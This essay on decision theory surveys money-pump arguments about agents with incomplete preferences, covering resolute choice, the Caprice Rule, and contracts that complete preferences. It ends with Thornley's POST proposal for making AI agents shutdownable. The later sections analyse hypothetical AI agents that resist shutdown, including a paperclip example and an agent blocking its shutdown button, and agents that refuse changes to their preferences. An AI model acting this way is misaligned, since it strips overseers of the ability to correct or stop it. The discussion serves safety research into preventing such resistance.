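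Prospectism, Hare's rule discussed earlier in connection with Peterson, gives the same verdict because the second gamble ranks higher on every completion of the agent's preferences. Some philosophers object that the rule then requires choosing an option that can't turn out better than the alternative in any state of the world. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* argues that existing arguments of this kind reach their conclusion too quickly, although it raises other problems for prospectism.

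Stochastic dominance doesn't rule out keeping A in the critics' tree. An agent that keeps A is certain to end up with something it likes at least as much as A, while an agent that trades has at most a 50 percent chance of doing so.

### A gamble with no preferred outcome

Suppose the agent holds C, which scores (6, 6) on its two evaluations, and a dealer offers to swap it for an even chance of A (10, 4) or B (4, 10), which averages (7, 7). If the agent prefers a lottery whenever its average is higher on both evaluations, it should accept, and refusing means missing a gain. But the agent has a preferential gap between C and each of A and B, so it doesn't prefer either possible outcome to C.

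Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* presents a similar case with apples and oranges. He proposes *Negative Dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He argues informally that the consumer takes home only one of the lottery's outcomes, never the lottery itself. If Negative Dominance is true, the agent misses no gain by keeping C.

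Lederman also suggests that averaging may be flawed because it ignores how the scores on the two evaluations are paired in each outcome. In the lottery over A and B, a high score on one evaluation always comes with a low score on the other. An even chance of (10, 10) or (4, 4) has the same average, (7, 7), but one of its outcomes is better than C on both evaluations.

Negative Dominance, however, conflicts with independence, the principle that an agent can ignore any chance that two options share. Lederman's proof of this conflict fits the running example if we change the numbers. The proof assumes that the agent values a lottery at its average when only one score varies, and that raising one score without lowering the other makes an option better.

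1. An even chance of (10, 6) or (2, 6) varies only on the first evaluation and averages (6, 6), so the agent finds it exactly as good as C. The same is true of an even chance of (6, 10) or (6, 2).
2. By independence, a lottery with a one in four chance of each of these four outcomes is also exactly as good as C.
3. Replace (2, 6) with (2, 10), and (6, 2) with (10, 2). Each change raises one score and leaves the other alone. By independence, the agent prefers the new lottery to C.
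4. Now group the outcomes differently. An even chance of (10, 6) or (10, 2) is as good as (10, 4), which is A. An even chance of (6, 10) or (2, 10) is as good as (4, 10), which is B. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good as an even chance of A or B.

The agent therefore prefers an even chance of A or B to C, although it prefers neither A nor B to C. The proof uses averaging only where a single score varies, and Lederman shows that weaker assumptions are enough. An agent that is risk-averse on each evaluation can face the same conflict.

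Lederman responds by exploring whether to give up independence. He proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with averaging for lotteries that contain no gaps between their own outcomes. But one odd result of the theory is that the four-outcome lottery in step 2 is no longer exactly as good as C, even though each half of it is. Lederman acknowledges that such violations of independence seem to be of a new kind and would need a new justification. Agents that violate independence may also face other money pumps.

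Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance using the example of a new employee choosing between two packages. One gives her $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other gives her an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days and so is worse in both respects. If she values money and vacation linearly, it seems reasonable for her to prefer the certain package, even if she wouldn't prefer it to either outcome of the uncertain one if that outcome were guaranteed. Negative Dominance rules this out. The example is persuasive because we can say exactly why the certain package is better, namely that she can expect more money and more vacation.

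Negative Dominance can also support an argument against gaps themselves. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) consider two people whose lives depend on a coin toss. In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. In the second, if the coin lands heads, both become artists with slightly better lives than the artist in the first lottery, and if it lands tails, both become bankers. Suppose that neither career is better than the other, and that the slight improvement doesn't change this.

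Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is better in the second. So the second lottery gives both people better prospects, and it seems better overall. Yet one can argue that an outcome with one artist and one banker is neither better nor worse than an outcome with two artists or two bankers, even if the two artists have slightly better lives. If so, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, and by Negative Dominance the second lottery isn't better. One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny the gap between the two lives.

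This argument is about how good lives and outcomes are, not one agent's preferences, but it relies on the same crucial premise. Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural reply for someone committed to gaps is to reject Negative Dominance. An agent that averages scores already rejects it.

Rejecting it creates a problem for defenders of gaps, however. Suppose the agent holds C, and the dealer tosses the coin *before* making an offer. He offers A for C if it lands heads and B for C if it lands tails. This variation isn't from a source either. The agent has a gap in both cases, so it may refuse either offer and be certain to keep C. But accepting whichever offer comes would have given it an even chance of A or B, which it prefers to C before the toss.

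Under averaging, this agent forgoes a gain in a tree where it makes only one choice, even if it knows the whole tree. The guarantee for short trees doesn't apply, because it covers only trees without chance. The agent can't take precautions, because it has nothing to decide before the coin lands. After the coin lands, what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way is irrelevant under decision-tree separability. The agent is free to accept, so missing the gain is permitted but not forced. Defenders of gaps can deny that this is a gain by accepting Negative Dominance, but then they have to give up independence or another assumption in Lederman's proof, and find another reply to the argument about the artist and the banker.

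### What if the agent can't foresee the offers?

In these trees, the agent knows which offers might come and how likely they are. Critics object that real agents often don't know this, even if they think carefully about the future. When someone offers the two people anchovy in exchange for mushroom, they can't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni for anchovy. A small decision tree leaves out most of the trades that might come up, in effect giving them a probability of zero. On this view, planning ahead protects agents with incomplete preferences only because the trees are simple.

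Defenders reply that the agent can use whatever probabilities it has. It predicts what it would do at each later choice, works out the lottery each present option leads to, and compares the lotteries. This method works for decision trees with any number of choices and chance events. If the agent knows that a better lottery is available, it can choose it, and missing one it didn't know about gives it no reason to change its preferences.

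This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty makes planning impossible, but it doesn't guarantee that a planner avoids missed gains, since the agent that holds C can know every probability and still refuse both offers. A planner also depends on its forecasts. If it wrongly thinks an offer of A− is unlikely, it may swap A for B, and then B for A− when the offer comes.

Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. It chooses Z over X, then pays a penny to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X. It could have had X for free at the start. One defender of gaps replied that an agent that knew about the later offers would have foreseen that choosing Z leads to X minus two pennies, and would have chosen X. But he added that he had become less convinced that advanced AI agents would know in advance which trades they will face. Without that assumption, he thought,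 there may after all be some reason to expect such agents to have transitive preferences.

The concession matters more for predicting what agents will be like than for judging whether they are rational, since a loss caused by ignorance doesn't count against an agent's preferences. But the loss is just as large, so whoever designs or trains the agent may want to prevent it, perhaps by having the agent commit in advance to how it will choose between options its preferences don't rank.

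## Can the agent keep its gaps and stop refusing by sticking to a plan?

In the single-souring tree, a resolute agent can safely accept the first trade because it will stick to its plan to keep B. The philosopher McClennen proposed resolute choice as an alternative to expected utility theory. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that a resolute agent's choice at a node depends on things outside the part of the tree that starts there.

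The agent still needs a way to decide which plans are worth adopting. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, proposed the *Caprice Rule*. Under this rule, the agent may not make a series of trades that ends in X if another available series ends in some Y that scores at least as high as X on every evaluation and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the plans that remain. Thornley draws two policies from the rule:

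- If I previously turned down some option, I will not settle on anything I like less.
- If I will be able to settle on some option later, I will not settle on anything I like less instead.

The table applies the rule to four of the earlier trees.

| Tree | Outcomes the rule excludes | Outcomes the agent may plan for | Where the plan breaks a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A− | A or B | B over A− at node 2 |
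| Three-choice | A−, B− | A or B | A over B− at node 3 |
| Precaution Money Pump | A−, A−−, B− | A or B | A over B− at offer 4 |
| Dual-Souring | A−, B− | A or B | B over A− at node 2, A over B− at node 3 |

In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent declines the first two offers because it expects to end up with A or B, and it prefers neither A− nor A−− to either of these. At offer 3, it has a preference gap between B and A, so it may take B or go on. If it goes on, it has a gap between A and B− at offer 4, and the first policy has it choose A because it has just turned down B. It pays nothing and never chooses against a strict preference.

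In the three-choice tree, the agent needs the second policy too. The first policy makes it take A at node 3. But at node 1 it hasn't turned anything down yet, so the first policy alone would let it keep A− and miss the dollar. The second policy requires it to enter, because it can then reach A. Precaution would now require this too, since entering could lead only to A or B. In the Dual-Souring tree, "turned down" has to include any outcome the agent could have reached by going the other way, even if nobody offered it that outcome directly.

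*There are no coherence theorems* gives a general proof that the first policy never makes an agent choose against a strict preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could conflict with its preferences only by ruling out Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, by transitivity, so both options are worse than the one the agent turned down. An agent that looked ahead wouldn't have put itself in that position.

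By contrast, every plan that lets the professor with the three contracts avoid paying the dean goes against one of his preferences. To keep the full professorship for free, he must decline the assistant post at the end, although he prefers it. To get the assistant post, he must first decline the associate post, which he prefers. To get the associate post, he must refuse to pay $20 for the full professorship, although he prefers the full professorship even at that price.

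### What Dynamic Strong Maximality guarantees

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves several theorems about a similar rule. The rule builds on *Strong Maximality*, which *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposed for single choices. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option it likes less than some other option, then any option it finds exactly as good as one it has already eliminated.

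The second step matters only if the agent's preferences aren't fully transitive. Suppose it prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Then only the second step eliminates Z. Bradley argues that rationality requires only *Suzumura consistency*, not transitivity, of agents with incomplete preferences. Suzumura consistency rules out cycles of preference and indifference that contain at least one strict preference.

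Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality* extends this rule to decision trees. At each node, the agent may follow any plan that is strongly maximal among those still available, unless that plan was worse than another one available at an earlier node. At offer 4 of the Precaution Money Pump, keeping A and taking B− are both strongly maximal, but the agent may not take B− because the earlier plan that ended in B was better.

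Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. An *invulnerable* agent is both, but every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, so an agent only has to be opportunistic to be invulnerable. Invulnerability therefore rules out missed gains, including those that the agent's preferences merely permit, like the missed dollar in the three-choice tree.

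His main results, for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences, are:

- Without chance, even a myopic agent that uses Strong Maximality is unexploitable, though it may still lose or miss something by accident.
- Without chance, an agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others, even if it reconsiders its plans at every node. It is therefore opportunistic.
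- With chance, such an agent's earlier and later judgments about its plans still agree, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- The agent can drop this last condition if it uses a suitable form of backward induction.

The first result is consistent with the Precaution Money Pump, which forces an agent with gaps to pay only if the agent looks ahead and takes precautions. A myopic agent holding A would decline to pay a dollar for it.

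The backward induction in the last result also differs from precaution. Whenever the agent reaches a tie, it splits the problem into separate cases, one for each choice it might make there, then solves each case and compares the solutions. In the three-choice tree, it considers one case in which it would take A at node 3 and another in which it would take B−. A precautionary agent instead considers both possibilities at once, so the chance of B− makes it give up on A. Petersen shows that splitting is enough with his dynamic rule but not with ordinary Strong Maximality.

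Planning also helps with the agent that holds C (6, 6) and will get an offer of A or B depending on a coin toss. The following calculation isn't from a source. Before the toss, the agent has four plans:

- Accept whichever offer comes, which averages (7, 7).
- Accept only A, which averages (8, 5).
- Accept only B, which averages (5, 8).
- Refuse both, which averages (6, 6).

Only the last plan is worse than another on both evaluations. A resolute agent can rule out that plan before the coin lands, even though the agent has no choice to make yet.

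These theorems describe what happens to an agent that uses the rule, but they don't show that the agent has any reason to follow it once the better options are gone.

### Why should a lost option matter?

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. The professor would need what Gustafsson calls the *Counter-Preferential Approach*, following a plan even when one prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's preferences at the moment of choice already reflect everything it cares about.

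An agent might instead change its preferences to fit its plan. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to adopt new preferences to avoid exploitation, there was probably something wrong with the old ones. Another suggestion is that adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate from it. He objects that people who have made a plan can usually still abandon it. Binding itself to a plan would also be an extra option in the decision tree, as when Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, and a dealer could make that option too expensive to be worth taking.

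Two other versions rely on the agent caring about sticking to its plans or about not being exploited. Gustafsson argues that if the agent cares about these things, its ordinary preferences between outcomes should already include them. He also doubts that it is rational to care about them for their own sake. An option the agent turned down earlier is a sunk cost, and merely having made a plan gives the agent no reason to carry it out now.

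Gustafsson considers a case from the economist Machina that seems to show that lost possibilities can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. After the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give the treat to Abigail, and this seems reasonable even though Benjamin can no longer win the toss. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving Abigail the treat fairly is a different outcome from giving it to her unfairly. The mother's preference is therefore about outcomes that are still available.

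The last version, the *Conservative Approach*, is the closest to Thornley's. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that this approach never makes an agent choose against its preferences, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required the approach. But he sees nothing irrational about deviating. Suppose the agent plans to decline every offer in the Precaution Money Pump and reaches the last one, where it can keep A or take B−. Presumably, its only reason for not planning to take B− was that it could have had B instead. That reason no longer applies, because B is no longer available.

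This shows at most that the agent *may* deviate from its plan, not that it will. The agent has a gap between A and B−, so its preferences don't determine which to choose, and it needs some other way to decide. It can stick to the plan without giving up anything it prefers. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz, who proposed a rule of this kind, stresses that it is rational to expect oneself to follow the plan. It is unclear whether Rabinowicz also thinks that deviating would be irrational.

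If the expectation is enough, the agent can decline every offer, confident that it will keep A. Precaution implies that the agent would still be irrational not to pay a dollar for A, even if it correctly predicted that it would keep A for free. This is as hard to believe as what precaution implies about an agent that is certain it will keep B in the single-souring tree, and it seems a better reason to doubt precaution than to doubt the plan.

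The disagreement matters less if we only want to predict what agents will do. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, whereas many writers on AI safety use similar arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. An AI agent that reliably follows its plans would be safe from these money pumps whether or not rationality requires it to follow them.

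### Does the plan fill the gaps?

If an agent has turned down A and reliably keeps B when offered A−, it behaves as if it preferred B to A−. Repeated choices like this might make an agent with gaps behave like one with complete preferences, a process called *trammelling*. Critics, including the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argue that planning ahead merely does this all at once, because the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan.

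Thornley's counterexample is an agent that trades A for B, trades B for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. The Caprice Rule allows this because the agent ends up with A and doesn't prefer any other available option to it. If the agent had complete preferences, the first two trades would suggest that it was indifferent between A and B, so it should prefer B+ to A and accept the last trade.

This reasoning works if the agent treats each offer as a separate decision, but not if it knows about all three from the start. An agent with complete preferences that ranked A above both B and B+ could accept B, knowing it could trade back, and then decline B+. A better test gives the agent separate choices that aren't part of one decision tree. If offered A, A+ and B, an agent with gaps might take A+ on one occasion and B on another. If offered only A and B, it might take A. An agent with complete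 preferences that was willing to take either A+ or B from the first menu would have to be indifferent between them, so it would always choose B over A.

Petersen answers the critics by distinguishing the options an agent is permitted to choose, those it must choose, and the one it actually chooses. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up. But it was equally free to walk towards the hay, so the prediction doesn't show that it preferred the water.

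The critics reply that actual behaviour is what matters for keeping an AI agent willing to be shut down. An agent that had chosen a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might then try to stop anyone from pressing it. Defenders say that an agent with gaps can refuse to sacrifice anything to make either B or B+ more likely than A. An agent with complete preferences can't refuse in both cases, at least if the sacrifices are small enough, because if it is indifferent between A and B it must prefer B+ to A.

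However, an agent that can refuse to pay might still choose to pay. Suppose the agent plans to get B, but there is an even chance that someone will replace B with A unless the agent pays $1. (This example isn't from a source either.) If it plans not to resist, it has an even chance of A or B, which averages (7, 7). If it plans to resist, it has an even chance of B or B−, which averages (3.5, 9.5). Taking A from the start gives it (10, 4). None of these plans beats another on both evaluations, so the Caprice Rule allows the agent to resist. Defenders accept that having several permissible options isn't enough to keep an agent willing to be shut down, and Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for this.

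Trammelling is harder to deny when the agent discovers new options along the way. Suppose it thinks it faces a single choice between A and B, and takes B. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap B for A−. The agent has a gap between B and A−, but if it never accepts anything worse than an option it knowingly turned down, it must keep B because it earlier turned down A.

Petersen proves that this has limits in trees without chance. If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, its choices stay as arbitrary as they were. For the case where it also discovers new outcomes, he divides all the outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent's choice then always remains arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. In the example, A and A− form one class and B forms another, and the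 agent can still choose freely between A and B.

This result assumes that comparability is transitive, which isn't true of the agent with two evaluations once large bonuses are possible. It can compare A with B plus $7, and B plus $7 with B, but it can't compare A with B. The assumption fits the shutdown proposal better. If an AI agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, and can compare any two of these, the histories of each length form a separate class.

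### What does the agent need to keep to its plan?

An agent that follows Thornley's policies must give up separability, because options it turned down earlier affect what it chooses now. But its history matters only when its preferences don't settle the choice, whereas a resolute professor would have to let his history override a preference.

The agent also needs to remember some of the options it has turned down, but not all of them. If it prefers one of these options to another, it can forget the worse one, because anything worse than the forgotten option is also worse than the one it remembers. By the last offer of the Precaution Money Pump, the agent has turned down A−, A−− and B, but needs to remember only A− and B. If it forgot B, it might take B−.

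Finally, the agent must be able to carry out its plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* asks whether this is psychologically feasible and treats the agent as a series of selves, one at each node. Backward induction describes what these selves do when they don't cooperate, and any cooperation between them violates separability. Cooperation should be easier for an agent with gaps than for the professor, because none of its selves has to give up something it prefers. But the self at the last offer has no preference for keeping A, so its preferences alone won't hold it to the plan. The agent needs a reliable disposition to break ties as it planned, which an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap lacks.

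## Would completing the preferences be better, and what would it cost?

The agent with two evaluations can complete its preferences by giving each evaluation a weight and ranking options by their weighted totals. Suppose one agent weights the first evaluation at 0.6 and the second at 0.4, and another does the reverse. For the first agent, A (10, 4) is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.

| Option | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
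|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| A− | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| A−− | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| B− | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Both agents have complete preferences. They keep all of the original agent's strict preferences because an option that scores higher on both evaluations also has a higher weighted total.

In the Precaution Money Pump, where a cautious agent with gaps in its preferences pays a dollar to keep A, neither of these agents pays anything. The first agent declines every offer because it values A more than anything the dealer offers. The second would pay a dollar for B at the last offer, because B less a dollar (B−) is worth 6.6 to it and A is worth only 6.4. It foresees this and takes B for free at the third offer. In the three-choice and Dual-Souring trees, the first agent also gets A and the second gets B, so neither forgoes a gain.

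Completion also helps an agent that holds C (6, 6) and is offered A or B depending on a coin toss. An agent with incomplete preferences could refuse both offers unless it had made a plan before the toss. C is worth 6 to both of the completed agents, so they accept whichever offer comes. No choice of weights would make an agent refuse both, because it would refuse A only if the first evaluation's weight were below 1/3 and B only if that weight were above 2/3.

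Agents with complete preferences don't need to remember what they turned down or stick to a plan, but they can miss profitable trades if they don't look ahead. In the single-sweetening tree, a myopic agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 refuses to swap A for B, so it never gets to swap B for A+. It misses the same dollar as an agent with incomplete preferences that follows the strict-improvement rule.

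### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps have an incentive to complete their preferences. They are the two people who share the pizza, and they rate the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David accept a new topping only if both prefer it. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The pair then has a complete ranking of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, from best to worst.

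A small version with made-up probabilities shows why both might sign. Suppose they start with cheese and get two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |
| With the contract | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 |

The contract makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, and leaves the chance of anchovy the same. The average rating rises from 19/9 to 20/9 for both people. John sometimes ends up with anchovy when he would have had mushroom, but he is equally likely to end up with pepperoni when he would have had anchovy.

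The contract doesn't always benefit John and David equally. Suppose the second offer is pepperoni half the time, and mushroom or anchovy a quarter of the time each. David now gives up anchovy for pepperoni twice as often as John gives up mushroom for anchovy. The contract raises John's average rating by 1/4 and leaves David's unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David tosses a coin when they sign, and gives up his veto only if it lands heads, the chance of anchovy stays at 1/3 and each person's average rating rises by 1/12.

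Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist more generally. They start with a contract under which John and David both give up their vetoes for certain. If this makes anchovy less likely than it was originally, they reduce the probability that David gives up his veto. If it makes anchovy more likely, they reduce John's. The chance of anchovy changes continuously, so at some point it returns to its original level, and the contract's net effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni. They conclude that an agent with gaps like these can always do better by making its preferences more complete, and that only agents that maximise a utility function have no such contracts left to sign.

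They acknowledge several problems. John and David ignore future offers when they trade, but sign a contract only because of those offers. This makes more sense if someone else, such as a designer, chooses the preferences in advance. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they might then be able to bet with each other. They also have to agree on how to share the gain, and the bargaining could fail.

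Contracts also cost something to draw up and enforce. In the first version of the example, signing is worth only 1/9 of a point to each person, so it makes sense only if the contract costs less than that. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that in real markets a third party could arrange such contracts for a share of the gains, and they expect most of the work to be designing and marketing the contracts.

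### Does a commitment make missed gains less likely?

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument depends on the rule John and David use. An agent that looks ahead and follows his Caprice Rule can accept anchovy to reach pepperoni without completing its preferences. He also questions whether completing its preferences would protect a myopic agent.

Suppose the agent will face one of two decision trees. In both, it first chooses between A and B. In the *A+ tree*, an agent that chose B can then swap it for A+. In the *B+ tree*, an agent that chose A can then swap it for B+. A myopic agent forgoes a gain if it chooses A in the A+ tree or B in the B+ tree.

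Let *p* be the probability that the agent chooses A. If the two trees are equally likely, its chance of forgoing a gain is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so committing it to always choosing A, or always choosing B, would make no difference. If the A+ tree has a probability of 0.6 and the B+ tree 0.4, the chance is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*). Committing the agent to B minimizes this chance, but only reduces it to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can avoid these results without completing its preferences.

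This calculation counts missed gains, whereas Wentworth and Lorell claim that a random commitment can move probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Their claim can be true even when the two trees are equally likely. Suppose a coin toss gives a myopic agent weights of either 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.45 and 0.55. With the first pair, A is worth 7.3, B 6.7 and B+ 7.7, so the agent always chooses A first, then accepts B+ in the B+ tree. With the second pair, it always chooses B first, then accepts A+ in the A+ tree. The table compares this agent with three others (neither side of the exchange gave these figures).

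| Agent | Equally likely results | Average scores | Chance of forgoing a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic with gaps, chooses A or B by coin toss and keeps it | A, B | (7, 7) | 1/2 |
| Myopic with weights set by coin toss | A, A+, B, B+ | (7.5, 7.5) | 1/2 |
| Precautionary with gaps, tosses a coin at each gap | A, A+, B, B+ | (7.5, 7.5) | 0 |
| Looks ahead with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | A+, B+ | (8, 8) | 0 |

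Completion therefore improves the myopic agent's average result, though the agent still misses gains just as often. Completion works here because the weights are nearly equal. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A would be worth 7.6 and B+ 7.4, so the agent would refuse B+.

The last row is the best on both evaluations, which seems to favour completion even for agents that look ahead. The precautionary agent sometimes takes B in the A+ tree and A in the B+ tree. Neither choice gives up a gain within its own tree, but together they average (7, 7) when the agent could have averaged (8, 8). An agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid this if it plans for both trees before learning which one it faces, because the Caprice Rule would then rule out that combination of choices.

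Thornley also warns against judging a commitment only by how rarely it leads to a missed gain. Suppose an agent with complete preferences holds A and can trade it for A minus $100. If it accepts, there is a 60 percent chance that the dealer will then give it A plus $1 in exchange, and a 40 percent chance that it will be left with A minus $100. A myopic agent misses a gain less often if its designer commits it to accepting, but accepting loses $39.40 on average. Thornley takes such cases to suggest that Wentworth and Lorell's result is more about the value of commitments for myopic agents than about incomplete preferences.

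### What does a completed agent pay for?

Suppose an agent with no preference between A and B completes its preferences by giving its two evaluations weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It then values A at 7.6 and B at 6.4, so it will pay up to $1.20 to swap B for A. With the weights reversed, it would pay up to $1.20 to make the opposite swap. In general, if the first evaluation's weight is *w*, A is worth 12*w* − 6 dollars more than B. Raising *w* by 0.01 therefore adds 12 cents to this difference, and the original preferences don't determine *w*.

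Paying $1.20 isn't a loss by the agent's original standards, because A minus $1.20 scores (8.8, 2.8), which still has a gap with B. But those standards gave the agent no reason to pay either. Kay would be in the same position if she put a price on swapping the painting course for the beach holiday just to have a price.

The agent also has to keep the same weights. If it pays $1 to swap B for A when its weights are 0.6 and 0.4, then pays another $1 to swap back when they change to 0.4 and 0.6, it ends up with B and has lost $2. So a completed agent needs to be consistent over time, just as a resolute agent does. But a resolute agent uses its plan only to break ties, whereas a completed agent will give up money because of its weights.

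Defenders of incomparability think that often no weights are correct. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, cites the philosophers Raz and Chang to support his view that gaps in preferences are an ordinary part of choosing. In his example, a customer at an ice cream shop chooses randomly between pistachio and mint, even on days when the mint comes with chocolate chips, which the customer likes. To have complete preferences, the customer would have to decide exactly how good the mint must be to match the pistachio.

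Gustafsson replies to a related worry, that nobody could compare every possible pair of options. He says complete preferences require only a disposition to rank any two options if the need arises. This makes completeness much less demanding, but it doesn't help an agent choose between a disposition to rank A first and a disposition to rank B first.

Forcing people to rank options can also mislead anyone who tries to learn from their choices. When developers train language models on human preferences, they usually show a person two answers and ask which is better, without letting them say the answers are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that the machine will treat a person forced to choose this way as irrational, because the person may choose randomly and reverse their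 choice when they see the same pair again. In their model, a machine that is too sure of what a person wants and treats the person as irrational has less reason to let that person overrule it.

### Would the agent resist completion?

An agent usually has a reason to keep the preferences it has. If it prefers X to Y and someone reverses that preference, it will later choose Y, which is worse by its present standards. Thornley doubts that this reason applies to gaps. If the agent has a gap between A and B and comes to prefer A, it will choose A, which isn't worse than B by its present standards. Wentworth points out that in Thornley's own counterexamples the agent never actively prefers to keep its gaps. In the same discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley concedes that this is still a problem for anyone who wants an AI agent's gaps to last.

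The philosopher Tim L. Williamson argues that agents will often want to keep the gaps in their preferences, because filling one changes how the agent chooses between other options, and some of those choices will look bad by its current preferences. Thornley wasn't convinced by a short version of this argument. The running example suggests that whether an agent will want to keep its gaps depends on how it compares lotteries.

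Suppose the agent has an even chance of getting A or B, and can pay 10 cents to raise the chance of A to 90 percent. After adopting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would pay, because paying is worth 7.38 and not paying is worth 7. Before adopting them, an agent that averages its scores compares (9.3, 4.5) with (7, 7) and has a preferential gap between them, so it has no objection to what its completed self would do. More generally, weighted totals preserve every preference such an agent has between lotteries. Its completed self will therefore never choose a lottery that it currently likes less than another available one, which supports Thornley's doubt.

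But some agents with gaps would object. Thornley (2025) describes a condition he calls *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. Suppose an agent that satisfies it has no preference between any of the possible results of a lottery. The agent then prefers that lottery to any other that makes some results worse and none better, and otherwise only changes how likely they are. Such an agent prefers not to pay the 10 cents. It can foresee that its completed self would pay, so it has a reason to refuse completion, as Williamson's argument predicts.

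Thornley defends the condition with another ice cream example. A wheel determines which flavour you get, and you have no preference between the flavours. For a dollar, the server will tilt the wheel towards one of them. If you are willing to let the wheel decide on Monday, it would be strange to pay to influence it on Tuesday.

He also expects training to produce agents that satisfy the condition. If an agent sent to fetch coffee bribes the barista to hand it the right-hand one of two identical cups, it wastes the user's money, and training will discourage this. But the agent is indifferent between identical cups, and averaging also implies that it shouldn't pay the bribe. When there is a gap instead, paying to make A more likely is better on one evaluation and worse on the other, and it isn't obvious that a competent agent must refuse. It seems easier to argue that designers should aim for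 the condition than that they can expect training to produce it.

### Why does the shutdown proposal need gaps?

Thornley wants designers to aim for incomplete preferences because of the *shutdown problem*, the problem of building capable AI agents that won't resist being turned off. He calls an agent's possible life a *trajectory*, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. He proposes a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), under which the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. This leaves gaps much wider than the one between A and B, which a $7 bonus closes. However good a longer trajectory is, the agent doesn't prefer it to a shorter one.

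Thornley defines preferences as patterns of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose randomly. He argues that this doesn't mean the agent would resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent never chooses between definite lengths of time before shutdown. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to each length, so resisting shutdown only changes those probabilities.

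In one of his examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Total paperclips if it shuts down early | 1 | 0 |
| Total paperclips if it shuts down later | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that completes its preferences by counting paperclips across all trajectories will resist shutdown, because resisting makes 0.6 more paperclips on average. Under POST, the agent has a preferential gap between the shorter and longer trajectories. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip at either length, and otherwise only shifts probability from one length to the other. If the agent also never gives up paperclips just to shift probability between lengths, a condition Thornley calls *Neutrality*, it always allows shutdown.

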